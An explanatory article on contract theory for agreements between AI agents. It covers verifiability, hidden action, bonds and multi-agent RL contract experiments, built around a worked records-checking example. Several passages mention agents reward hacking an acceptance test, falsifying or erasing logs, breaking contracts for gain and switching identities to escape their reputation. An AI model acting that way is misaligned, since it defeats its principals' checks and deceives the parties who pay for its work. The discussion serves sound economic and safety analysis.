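# Observing and proving compliance in contracts between AI agents

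## What can be seen and what can be proved about a contract between AI agents

A contract between AI agents is an agreement in which software acting for one person or firm promises something to software acting for another, usually for money. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, takes it using the tools it has, and checks the result. One agent may hire another to clean a dataset or test some code. Someone then has to find out whether the hired agent did the work, and if the two sides disagree, someone has to prove it to a third party. Economists, who have developed contract theory since the 1970s by studying managers, insurers and suppliers, treat these as separate problems because people often know things they cannot prove.

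Trade between AI agents is at an early stage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, reports from talks with industry in mid-2026 that firms rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, and that they give the agents that deal with outsiders narrow jobs and strict limits. The technical infrastructure is further along. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) traces its development from x402, a May 2025 protocol that lets software pay for data and computing over the web, to ERC-8183, a February 2026 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Under ERC-8183, a client deposits the fee for a job, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider is paid or the client is refunded.

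### Who promises, and who decides

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a contract that is about as small as a working one can be. A user asks for a copy of a file at another site and for confirmation that it arrived. An operator, rather than the agent that will do the copying, fills in a template with a condition that a machine can check, a start time and a deadline, the responsible component, and a recovery plan. This is a programmatic contract because a program evaluates its terms. Agents can also negotiate contracts in natural language, as in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026). These contracts do not execute themselves, so each agent must still choose whether to perform or defect after agreeing.

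A party breaches a contract when it fails to do what the terms require, whatever its motive. In the file-copying system, the verdict establishes whether the agent met its obligation, but not why it failed if it didn't. In one failure, the service accepted the agent's call and its health indicator stayed green, but the state that the call should have changed did not change.

Identifying the parties takes more care. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) imagines Alice, a bank's payments agent, and Bob, the treasury agent of one of the bank's corporate customers. A payment between them binds both companies, yet neither agent can read the credit agreement or the limits on its own authority while it acts, and no register ties either agent to its company. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe two ways to establish who is responsible. The law could require every contracting agent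 to be registered to a person or firm that answers for it, or it could give agents legal personality, with assets that a court can seize. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin" identification for tying each AI action to a human principal, and they think the law will eventually need more than that. For a contract written today, it is safer to treat the person or firm behind the agent as the party and to name them in the terms.

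The adjudicator, which decides whether the parties kept the contract, may be a court, an arbitrator, a program or a language model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) combines the last two. An AI judge compares the output with the terms and returns pass or fail, and a smart contract (a program that holds money and moves it by coded rules) then makes or withholds the payment. Some agreements last without an adjudicator. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) lists a private actor's decision to cut off a valuable relationship as one means of enforcement, and agreements that rely on that threat are called relational contracts.

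### Private, observable and verifiable facts

An agent hires another to check customer records against their sources. Only the worker knows how many records it compared with the source and how many it guessed from the pattern of the rest, so that fact is private. Partway through the job, the buyer's database runs very slowly for an hour. The slowdown is observable because both agents notice it, but neither keeps a log, so the worker can't prove it if it later uses the slowdown as an excuse. The delivery time is verifiable because a file server that neither side controls records it in a timestamp the adjudicator can read.

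A fact is observable when the parties to the contract see it, even if they can't prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable when someone can prove it to the adjudicator, so that a payment can depend on it. *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, lists several obstacles to paying for an action. The buyer may not see the action. Even if the buyer does, the parties may be unable to describe it fully in advance. Even if they describe it well, a court "(or some other contract-enforcer)" may be unable to verify what happened. For AI agents, that other enforcer may be a program or a judging model, and what it can verify may differ a good deal from what a court can.

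Whether a fact is verifiable also depends on the cost of proving it. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, call a fact nonverifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the incentive is worth. They object to theorists who assume that a court can either establish a fact without cost or error or cannot establish it at all. Parties lower the cost by settling, renegotiating, or agreeing beforehand on who bears the burden of proof. The same fact can therefore be verifiable in a contract worth $1 million but not in one worth $10.

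Whether something can be proved also depends on who holds the evidence, because a court acts on the evidence that the parties choose to submit. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2000) stresses this with the example of a debtor and a creditor. The debtor can produce a receipt or a cancelled cheque only if it paid, but it can find a friend to testify that it paid whether or not it did, so the testimony does not help the court tell the two cases apart. Suppose a document exists only when a worker has been careless, and only the worker has it. A clause that fines the worker when the document appears is useless, because the worker will never submit it. If careful work leaves a document that careless work does not, the parties can get the result they wanted by fining the worker unless it produces that document.

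Engineers often use the word "verifiability" more loosely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as the relative difficulty and cost of validating a task's outcome. By this definition, verifiability is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. This is a useful measure of how hard it is for a buyer to check the outcome, but a buyer that has checked it may still have no evidence that would persuade an adjudicator.

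### Incomplete contracts

Economists measure real agreements against an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe as an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. An incomplete contract leaves some situations unaddressed, or cannot depend on some facts that matter. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, with a long contract for pure coal. Nobody can list every impurity in advance. If ash turns out to be the one that matters ten years later, the mine may be entitled to deliver ashy coal and charge a high price for anything better. Economists call this hold-up, and the remedy Hart studies is changing who controls the mine.

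Contracts between software agents can also omit a term that matters. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agreement requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Every booking satisfies its clause, but the traveller cannot use the trip. Better evidence would not help, since each booking is easy to verify and the fault is a missing term. An instruction to "check each record carefully" has the opposite problem, because it is easy to write but hard to prove that the worker did not follow it.

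Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list reasons why contracts have gaps. Drafters may fail to foresee a contingency, decide that covering it is not worth the effort, or know that no enforcer could verify it at reasonable cost. Sometimes they deliberately omit a clause because asking for it could reveal information. For example, a party that asks for a clause about late data may reveal that it expects its data to be late.

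### The records job

Much can depend on one unprovable fact. Suppose a buyer agent pays a worker agent 10 to check 1,000 records, and the worker can check them carefully or carelessly.

| | Careful work | Careless work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker | 6 | 1 |
| Value to the buyer | 16 | 4 |
| Joint gain (value minus cost) | 10 | 3 |
| Chance of passing an acceptance test | 95% | 60% |

The buyer can order an audit at a cost of 4. The worker can post a bond of 20. The worker's outside option (what it earns if it turns the job down) is 0.

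The worker's care is a hidden action, meaning conduct by one party that the other cannot see directly, and the incentive problem it creates is called moral hazard. If the buyer pays 10 either way, a careful worker keeps 10 − 6 = 4 and a careless one keeps 10 − 1 = 9. The buyer gains 6 from careful work and loses 6 on careless work, so a buyer that expects carelessness will not offer 10. The two could still trade careless work at a price between 1 and 4, but their joint gain would be 3 instead of the 10 from careful work. If care were verifiable, the contract could pay 10 for careful work and nothing for careless work. The problem would then disappear, because the worker would gain 4 by being careful and lose 1 by being careless.

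*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) points out that companies that sell language models usually charge by subscription or per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Neither fee depends on quality. In the standard model that the paper presents, by contrast, payments depend on outcomes because the buyer cannot see actions.

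Payment can depend on the result of the acceptance test. The test is also a compliance signal, meaning any evidence correlated with compliance, such as a log or a delivery record. It is a poor signal because about 5 of every 100 careful jobs fail and about 60 of every 100 careless jobs pass. An adjudicator who treated every failure as a breach and every pass as compliance would condemn some careful workers and clear most careless ones. An audit is a costly check on what a party did or what conditions it faced, and it can also be wrong. An audit costing 4 would use up two-thirds of the buyer's gain from careful work, which is reason enough not to audit every job.

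A bond is money that a party deposits and loses if the adjudicator finds it in breach. Bonds matter because of limited liability, a bound on how much a party can lose. Dütting and colleagues express that bound by ruling out negative payments, so at worst the worker bears the cost of the job and goes unpaid. With a bond of 20, the worker could also lose twice its fee. Gatta and colleagues argue that such a stake reduces the temptation to cheat but can also make honest work more expensive.

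### What differs when the parties are AI agents

A person could also do the records job. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cautions that people, firms and experts can show each of the features that seem peculiar to AI agents, such as private objectives and unobserved actions. The paper finds that the combination of these features is typical of AI, as is a designer's power to control an agent's access to tools, communication channels and computing resources.

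Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle give an agent rewards that leave it no reason to slack. Such rewards could make much monitoring unnecessary inside a single firm. They help less between two firms, because the worker's owner chooses the model and the computing budget, and keeps the 5 saved on a careless job. Agents also go wrong without anyone intending to cheat. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but still worry about reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its stated objective and defeats the purpose behind it. An agent that learned to pass the acceptance test without opening the records would be reward hacking.

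An AI agent's owner can log its every action, run the task again, or give a copy of the agent the same job and compare the results. In this respect agents ought to be easier to supervise than people. These advantages shrink when the contract is between two firms. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation has its own logs and monitoring, which are not connected by default, so the buyer may be unable to see even a perfect log on the worker's servers. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records where nobody has built robust record-keeping. Language models also do not succeed consistently across repeated trials, so a careful second run is weak evidence that the first was careful.

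The work itself can be hard to judge. Software tests catch many coding errors quickly, but Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where checking an answer takes a qualified practitioner. Agents can also work faster than people can check. A person who spent thirty seconds on each of the 1,000 records would need more than eight hours to recheck a job that an agent might finish in minutes, and Reid and colleagues expect oversight designed around human pace to become saturated. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. Using more agents to check the work helps only partly, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten copies is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviewers.

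Agents can also disappear or change names, which makes it hard to hold them to a contract. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. When investigators call three months later about intrusions into a defence contractor's network, some of those agents no longer exist and nobody can say which one authorised what. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that builds up a reputation, uses it to attract larger jobs, takes the money in one of them and starts again under a new name. The cheaper a new name is and the faster a new reputation grows, the less the old reputation restrains the agent. They note that the same is true of any anonymous online seller. Software, however, can create and discard identities automatically. A bond is more robust because the money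 is still there after the agent has gone.

People who design or judge such a contract usually start by checking what the existing experiments assume. They then choose what payment will depend on, collect evidence, set audits and penalties, and keep the auditors honest. When disputes arise, they consider whether bad luck played a part, which agent was responsible, and what the contract's words meant. Last, they deal with performance that nobody can prove and test the whole arrangement.

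## Reading contract experiments that assume full observation

Most experiments with contracting AI agents run in a simulator that keeps a perfect record of what every agent did, and researchers can easily let the contract use that record. Doing so assumes full observation, meaning that the contract can read every relevant state and action without error. This assumption may appear only in a paper's payment formula. Readers can find it by listing the formula's inputs, because the experiment treats all of them as verifiable.

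AI researchers have long written contracts this way. Kraus (1996) described contracts between automated agents in which the principal, the party that sets the payments, bases the other party's fee on what the principal observes. Newer experiments keep this form but often let the principal observe everything.

### A contract that nobody can break

The standard example is *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), which tests whether selfish agents will sign binding agreements that make the group better off. Through reinforcement learning, the agents try actions and come to favour those that bring more reward. They play a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state *s*, and each agent chooses an action. The state and the agents' combined choices, called the joint action *a*, determine each agent's reward *Rᵢ(s, a)* and the probability of each next state.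 In a social dilemma, the group's total reward falls when each agent does what is best for itself.

A contract adds a transfer *θᵢ(s, a)* to each agent's reward. The transfers sum to zero across the agents, so the group's total reward can rise only if the agents behave differently. Zero-sum transfers also cause a problem when several agents could be to blame, because any fine on one agent becomes income for another. The full-observation assumption is that the transfer depends directly on the state *s* and the actions *a*, with no sensor, log or witness in between.

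Before play starts, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, the simulator applies the transfers automatically, which is why Christoffersen and colleagues remark that a contract in their set-up cannot be "broken". An agent can still take an action that the contract discourages, but it cannot avoid the resulting transfer.

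*Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* distinguishes regimented systems, whose designers make violations impossible, from systems that rely on enforcement, where agents can violate a rule but the threat of a loss gives them a reason not to. Enforcement requires someone to observe an action and recognise it as compliance or violation. In *Get It in Writing*, agents are free to choose their conduct but cannot withhold payment, and the simulator observes their actions and recognises violations. Agents given a real choice may behave worse. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents built on language models violated contracts when it suited them.

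### Why every equilibrium is jointly optimal

In their main theorem, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the game is fully observable and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the group the highest total reward it can achieve. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own strategy from any point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

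The records job shows why. Suppose payment could depend directly on the worker's care and the price were negotiable. The buyer offers 6 for careful work and nothing for careless work. A careful worker breaks even, a careless one loses 1, and one that refuses gets 0, so the worker has no reason to refuse. (If it hesitated, the buyer could add a tiny amount.) The buyer keeps 16 − 6 = 10, which is the whole joint gain. If it bought careless work for 1 instead, it would keep only 3.

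The same logic works with more agents. A proposer must leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract, and it keeps the rest, so it wants to maximize the total. The theorem needs a rich set of contracts because the contract must be able to punish every departure from the best plan. The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair split. If the worker made the proposal, it could ask for 16 and keep the entire 10.

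Every step depends on a contract that can tell careful work from careless work, which the acceptance test cannot reliably do.

### What the contracts read in three games

Christoffersen and colleagues tested simple one-move games and three longer ones. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river, but clearing it earns an agent nothing directly. In Harvest, apples grow back more easily where other apples remain nearby, so picking too many ruins the orchard. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance and several cars approach a point where their lanes join, and the cars can delay the ambulance by going first.

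| Game | What the contract reads | Who could measure it outside a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | How much waste each agent clears | An inspector or sensor that can tell who removed what |
| Harvest | Who picks an apple, and how many apples are growing around it | Someone who surveys the orchard before each picking |
| Emergency Merge | Distances between the cars and the ambulance at the merge | Roadside cameras, or the vehicles' own position records |

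Emergency Merge would be the easiest to reproduce. A camera owned by neither side could record the distances, although the cars' owners would hold any position data from inside them. Harvest would be much harder because picking an apple changes what has to be measured. An inspector who finds a thin patch of trees afterwards cannot tell whether it was thin before. The Cleanup contract has a different weakness, since a firm paid for each piece of rubbish it removes from a real river could raise the count by tipping some in first.

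The researchers also decided in advance what the transfers would depend on, and left the agents to negotiate the amount. The agents never had to discover that thin patches matter in Harvest or agree on what counts as thin, although people who draft contracts often spend most of their effort on such questions.

Published code makes such choices easier to find. The code for these experiments, Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has a table that pairs each game with its contract. One file defines all the contracts, and another adds them to the games as "wrappers", pieces of code that sit between the game and the agents. A reader can find out what information a contract relies on by noting every variable that the transfer uses in the file that defines the contracts.

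The table includes two versions of Cleanup that use the same contract. In one, the agents receive images, and in the other, they receive a list of features that the researchers chose by hand. An experimenter can therefore restrict what the agents see while the contract still uses the simulator's internal record. "Partial observation" in a paper may mean only that the agents had a limited view, so it is worth checking separately what information the payment rule uses.

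### What the experiments found

The researchers ran the longer games with two, four and eight agents and compared contracting with three alternatives. Under joint training, a single controller chose every agent's action to maximise the total reward. Under separate training, each agent pursued its own reward without contracts. Under gifting, agents could give each other reward but could not bind themselves to do so.

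Contracting generally produced a higher total than separate training or gifting, though not in every game at every group size. The comparison with gifting is more informative because agents can pay each other in both cases. Contracts add a commitment to pay under stated conditions, and that commitment seems to account for much of the improvement.

The joint controller is a less reliable benchmark than it seems. An optimal one would do at least as well as any contract, because it can order any behaviour that contracts could induce. But the controller has to search through combinations of actions, and eight agents with eight possible moves each have about 16.8 million combinations at every step. If contracting beats the joint controller in a large group, the controller has probably failed to learn the best plan.

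Learning also makes contracts harder to use than the theorem suggests. Agents that have not yet learned how to behave under a good contract gain nothing from it, so they may reject it early in training and never discover its benefits. Christoffersen and colleagues reduced this exploration problem by having agents first practise under many different contracts and then learn which ones to propose and accept.

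The published code offers an alternative second stage, in which a solver uses the agents' learned estimates of their future rewards to look for the contract with the highest total reward that all of them would accept. This is convenient in a laboratory, but it adds another kind of full observation because the solver has access to every agent's estimates. Two competing firms would not normally show a neutral program how much each stood to gain, and either could profit by lying about it.

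### When the next state gives the action away

A contract may not need to read actions if their consequences reveal them. Christoffersen and colleagues call the necessary condition "detectable deviations". Take the set of states that can follow the agreed action, and the set that can follow a deviation from it. The two sets must be disjoint, meaning that they have no state in common:

supp *T*(· | *s*, *a*) ∩ supp *T*(· | *s*, *a′*) = ∅

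Here *T* gives the probabilities of the next states, "supp" is the set of states with a probability above zero, *a* is the agreed action and *a′* is the deviation. When the condition holds, a contract that depends only on the next state can punish every deviation without ever punishing compliance.

Suppose a supplier agrees to fill a tank with 100 litres but might put in only 90. If the gauge is accurate to within 2 litres, it will read between 98 and 102 after a full delivery and between 88 and 92 after a short one, so any reading shows which delivery was made. If the error can be as large as 6 litres, the ranges become 94 to 106 and 84 to 96. A reading of 95 could then follow either delivery, so the condition fails.

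The condition is strict because it covers every possible state, however unlikely. It fails if even one honest delivery in a million looks short. The records job fails it by a much wider margin, because most careless jobs pass the acceptance test, as most careful ones do. Most logs, tests and judging models have the same problem to some degree.

A contract that fails the condition loses the theorem's guarantee, but it isn't necessarily useless. The imperfect evidence may still provide some incentive, though the theorem doesn't establish how much.

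### A Prisoner's Dilemma with errors

In the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Get It in Writing*, each of two players cooperates or defects. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The contract makes a defector pay the other player 1.5, which is more than the gain from defecting, so each player now prefers to cooperate.

Now suppose that the adjudicator makes mistakes. It fines a defector with probability *q* and a cooperator with probability *f*, the false accusation rate. A defector expects to pay 1.5*q* and a cooperator 1.5*f*. Any fine that the other player pays is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Cooperation is worthwhile only if

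1.5(*q* − *f*) > 1

If the adjudicator catches 80% of defectors and wrongly fines 20% of cooperators, defecting adds only 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 to an agent's expected fine. That is less than the gain of 1 from defecting, so defection is again the better choice. The fine would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, to restore cooperation.

| Defectors fined (*q*) | Cooperators fined (*f*) | Does a fine of 1.5 work? | Fine must exceed |
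|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0% | Yes | 1.25 |
| 80% | 10% | Yes | 1.43 |
| 80% | 20% | No | 1.67 |
| 60% | 40% | No | 5.00 |
| 50% | 50% | No | No fine works |

A fine's deterrent effect depends on the gap between the rate at which the adjudicator catches defectors and the rate at which it falsely accuses compliant players. An 80% catch rate alone doesn't determine whether the contract works, because halving the false accusation rate from 20% to 10% would make the original fine sufficient without catching any more defectors. If the adjudicator fines both kinds of player equally often, a larger fine increases what they stand to lose but gives them no more reason to comply.

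A larger fine also falls on cooperators who are falsely accused. At a fine of 1.67 and a false accusation rate of 20%, each cooperator expects to pay about 0.33 and receive the same amount from the other, so they break even on average. In any one game, though, a cooperator has a 16% chance of paying while the other does not, if the errors are independent. In the 60/40 row, a cooperator has a 40% chance of owing more than 5, and a cautious player might refuse to sign at all. Limited liability can also rule out the larger fine. If a player can lose at most 1.5, a fine of 1.67 is not possible, so the 80/20 adjudicator is not accurate enough.

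None of this arises in the original experiment, where *q* is 100% and *f* is zero. Its results therefore show that a fine of 1.5 works when the evidence is perfect, but a small drop in accuracy can reverse them.

### Paying for outcomes when actions are hidden

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the principal cannot see what the agent does. The principal sees the current state, offers a payment for each possible outcome, and pays for the one that occurs. The payments cannot be negative (limited liability).

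In one of their examples, making an effort costs the agent 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90% of the time. Making no effort costs nothing and produces the good outcome 10% of the time. The good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, and the bad one is worth nothing. Both outcomes can follow either action, so this example fails the detectability condition.

In a single step, the contract can make effort worthwhile for both sides even though no outcome proves what the agent did. If the principal pays *b* for a good outcome, the agent earns 0.9*b* − 0.8 on average from effort and 0.1*b* from idleness, so effort is at least as good when *b* is 1 or more. At a payment of 1, the principal keeps 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 from an unpaid, idle agent.

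If the principal could see effort, it would pay exactly 0.8, the agent's cost of effort, and keep 0.6. When effort is hidden, the agent's expected pay is 0.9, so 0.1 of the gain moves from the principal to the agent. Hiding effort in this example therefore leaves the joint gain at 0.6 and changes only how the parties divide it.

That depends on the numbers. If the good outcome is worth *v* instead, effort increases the joint gain whenever *v* is above 1, but the principal profits from inducing it only when 0.9(*v* − 1) is greater than 0.1*v*, which requires *v* to be above 1.125. At *v* = 1.1, effort is worth its cost, but the principal won't pay for it. The theorem in *Get It in Writing* predicts that the parties would make this deal with full observation, but hidden action and limited liability prevent it.

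Allowing a small penalty would solve the problem. A principal that paid 0.9 for a good outcome and charged 0.1 for a bad one would give the agent the same incentive but leave it no surplus, so the principal would want effort whenever effort was efficient. This is one reason to ask the agent for a bond.

Ivanov and colleagues find such contracts in longer games by working out the agent's best response to the current payments, then the principal's best payments given that response, and repeating. In a game of *T* steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. When the game is too large to solve exactly, they use neural networks to estimate the value of each choice. If those estimates are slightly wrong, a payment that leaves the agent exactly indifferent may fail to induce the intended action, so they also consider "nudging", or paying a little extra to make that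 action clearly better.

The approach still gives the principal a lot of information. During training, the principal can see the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth, and it loses that access only in a later test with an agent whose workings it cannot inspect. A buyer dealing with another firm's agent would have to learn that agent's costs some other way. The principal also observes the state and the outcome without error. If the outcome is determined by a test that the worker can tamper with, an experiment that hides only the action from the principal leaves out part of the problem.

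Behaviour is also easier to observe in their largest experiment than in the theory behind it. In the Coin Game, two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour, so the group does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone. The state contains the position of every agent and coin, so it should be fairly simple to work out who took which coin. The learned payments produced much higher welfare than a simpler, hand-written scheme modelled on *Get It in Writing*, for the same total subsidy. This is good evidence for targeting payments more precisely, but much weaker evidence about how contracts perform when compliance can't be observed reliably.

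Ivanov and colleagues note a special case of their framework in which each action produces a different outcome. The principal can then always infer the action, so the problem of hidden action disappears. A paper that describes its contracts as "outcome-based" therefore still has full observation if no two actions can produce the same outcome.

### How far later work relaxes the assumption

*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of *Get It in Writing*, extends the theory to partial observation, but with a weaker result. The guarantee of joint optimality still applies only to fully observable games. For other games, the paper shows that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare. Designers therefore have a reason to let payments depend on more facts, if those facts are available.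 The result does not establish how close the parties will get to the highest possible total welfare, or whether the extra evidence is worth collecting.

*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model almost identical to that of Ivanov and colleagues, but makes payments depend on the next state. The principal has to learn good contracts by trying them. For several classes of problem, its cumulative loss compared with the best contract grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method can handle a principal that does not know its environment, but it still requires accurate observation of the next state.

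Recent papers can also assume full observation. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal and an agent who both learn over time, and shows that under certain conditions their combined welfare approaches the best possible level. At every step, the principal posts a payment, written *τ(a)*, for each action the agent might take, and the agent collects the payment for the action it chooses. The payment depends directly on the action, so the principal has to observe it. In Helou's example of an insurer that offers discounts to a client, the insurer would need to know what the client had done, which insurers often struggle to find out.

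Some of the newest experiments relax a different assumption. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies agents that differ, and finds that a principal can learn a single linear contract that evens out their results without reducing overall performance. A linear contract pays a fixed share of the outcome, so it requires no knowledge of individual actions, but someone must still measure the outcome. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on searching efficiently for feasible and effective contracts. A better search method helps a designer use the available evidence but cannot make that evidence more reliable.

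### Which conclusions carry over

The evidence that learning agents can benefit from binding agreements applies fairly well to settings without full observation. Agents that pursue only their own reward can learn to propose and accept transfers that change what is best for each of them, and these transfers do not need perfect evidence to work. The contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma still works if the adjudicator is right often enough, and the one in the example from Ivanov and colleagues works even when no outcome proves what the agent did.

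The claim that every equilibrium is jointly optimal does not carry over to settings without full observation. With hidden action and limited liability, parties can fail to make worthwhile deals. The specific transfers from the simulated games do not carry over either, because a fine that is large enough with perfect evidence may be too small with an ordinary log or test. The experiments also leave out careful drafting and producing evidence that can prove or disprove that an action was allowed, which Corrao, Flynn and Sastry treat as a precondition of enforcement.

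The measured gains are best read as what contracts could achieve if that work were free. In the records job, full observation yields a joint gain of 10. If the buyer had to order an audit of every job to learn whether the worker was careful, an error-free audit costing 4 would reduce the gain to 6. The contract would still be worth having, since careless work yields only 3, but a simulator that supplied the information for free would overstate the joint gain by two-thirds.

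## Choosing what the contract pays on

A contract can pay for an action, an outcome or a proxy. In the records job, the action is comparing each record with its source, the outcome is the corrected records' value to the buyer, and the proxy is the acceptance test. Paying for careful work would be best, but the adjudicator can't see how carefully the worker compared the records. The outcome is closer to what the buyer wants, but it may take months to appear and depends on much that the worker doesn't control. It is also hard to use in a dispute, because a party usually can't establish a breach just by claiming a loss and needs evidence of what the other side did, as *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) notes. Many contracts therefore pay on proxies, and the designer has to decide which ones to use.

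### When a signal adds information

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an imperfect signal can improve a contract that already pays on a result. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that a signal is valuable if and only if it says something about the hidden action that the result does not already say. Write *x* for the result, *y* for the extra signal and *a* for the action. The signal is worthless when the probability of seeing both splits into two parts:

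*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x* | *a*) · *h*(*y* | *x*)

The second part does not contain *a*. Once the result is known, the signal is equally likely after careful and careless work.

Suppose a server issues a certificate whenever the records pass the acceptance test. Careful workers earn the certificate more often than careless ones, but anyone who already knows the test result learns nothing more from it. Comparing a random sample of the records with their sources would add information, because careless work that passes the test might still fail the comparison.

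A signal can also help by showing the role of luck. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks. If the owner can tell whether the repairman was responsible for the part that failed, the contract should pay him more when he wasn't. He has no control over the other parts, but knowing that one of them failed makes an early breakdown weaker evidence of poor work.

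The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it after careful work divided by the probability of seeing it after careless work. A ratio above 1 is evidence of care, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016) explains that, in the standard model with two actions, the best contract pays a bonus for evidence of care and imposes a penalty for evidence against it, and both grow with the strength of the evidence. The payments have to follow the evidence even though the buyer already knows the worker will choose to be careful, because that is what makes care worthwhile for the worker.

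Passing the acceptance test is weak evidence of care, because careful work is about 1.6 times as likely to pass as careless work (0.95 ÷ 0.60). Failing is stronger evidence of carelessness, because careless work is eight times as likely to fail as careful work (0.40 ÷ 0.05).

Holmström's result applies even to very noisy signals if they cost nothing to collect and use, but it does not measure how much a signal is worth. It also assumes that the worker dislikes risk. Chaigneau and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point to a more technical assumption, that one can find the worker's best choice by looking only at small changes in effort.

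### Paying on the acceptance test alone

Suppose the buyer pays *b* if the records pass and nothing if they fail. A careful worker expects to keep 0.95*b* − 6, and a careless one 0.60*b* − 1. Care is worthwhile only if

0.95*b* − 6 ≥ 0.60*b* − 1, which means 0.35*b* ≥ 5

The bonus must be at least 14.29. The original price of 10 is too low even if the buyer pays it only on a pass, because a careful worker would keep 3.50 and a careless one would keep 5.

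At a bonus of 14.29, a careful worker's expected pay is 0.95 × 14.29 = 13.57. The worker keeps 7.57 after its costs, and the buyer keeps 16 − 13.57 = 2.43. The buyer would keep 3 by offering a flat payment of 1 for careless work, so it does that instead. The joint gain then falls from 10 to 3, even though neither side has cheated or misjudged the other.

Both sides would gain if the worker paid the buyer 1 in advance for the bonus contract. The buyer would then keep 3.43 instead of 3, and the worker would keep 6.57 instead of nothing. Limited liability rules this out because the worker can't make a payment to the buyer, but a bond can overcome this restriction.

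The worker must still end up 14.29 better off by passing than by failing, but part of that difference can now come from money it loses if it fails. Each unit the worker would forfeit lowers the payment needed for a pass by one unit and raises the buyer's expected profit by the same amount.

| Worker forfeits on a failure | Buyer pays on a pass | Buyer keeps on average | Worker keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
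| 0 | 14.29 | 2.43 | 7.57 |
| 0.57 | 13.71 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 4.29 | 10.00 | 6.71 | 3.29 |
| 7.57 | 6.71 | 10.00 | 0 |

Any forfeit above 0.57 makes careful work the more profitable choice for the buyer. The worker's bond of 20 is more than enough for every row, and the contract restores the full joint gain of 10 without a better test. This fits Harris and Raviv's (1979) finding that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings.

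The bond has two drawbacks that these averages don't show. In the last row, 5% of careful workers do the job properly and still lose 7.57, so a worker who dislikes risk would ask for more pay. If forfeited money goes to the buyer, the buyer is 14.29 better off when a given job fails the test than when it passes, which is a good reason not to let the buyer run the test.

The required payment is also sensitive to errors in the estimated pass rates. If careless work passes 65% of the time instead of 60%, the difference in pay between passing and failing must rise to 5 ÷ 0.30, or 16.67, and a worker offered 14.29 will be careless. Dütting and colleagues list this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of optimal contracts.

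### What a better signal is worth

Without a bond, the cost of motivating care depends on the likelihood ratio *L* of the result that triggers payment. The worker saves 5 by being careless, so its expected pay must be at least

5 ÷ (1 − 1/*L*)

For the acceptance test this again gives 13.57. A slightly better test would change the buyer's choice. If careless work passed 58% of the time, expected pay would be 12.84 and the buyer would keep 3.16, more than the 3 it makes from careless work.

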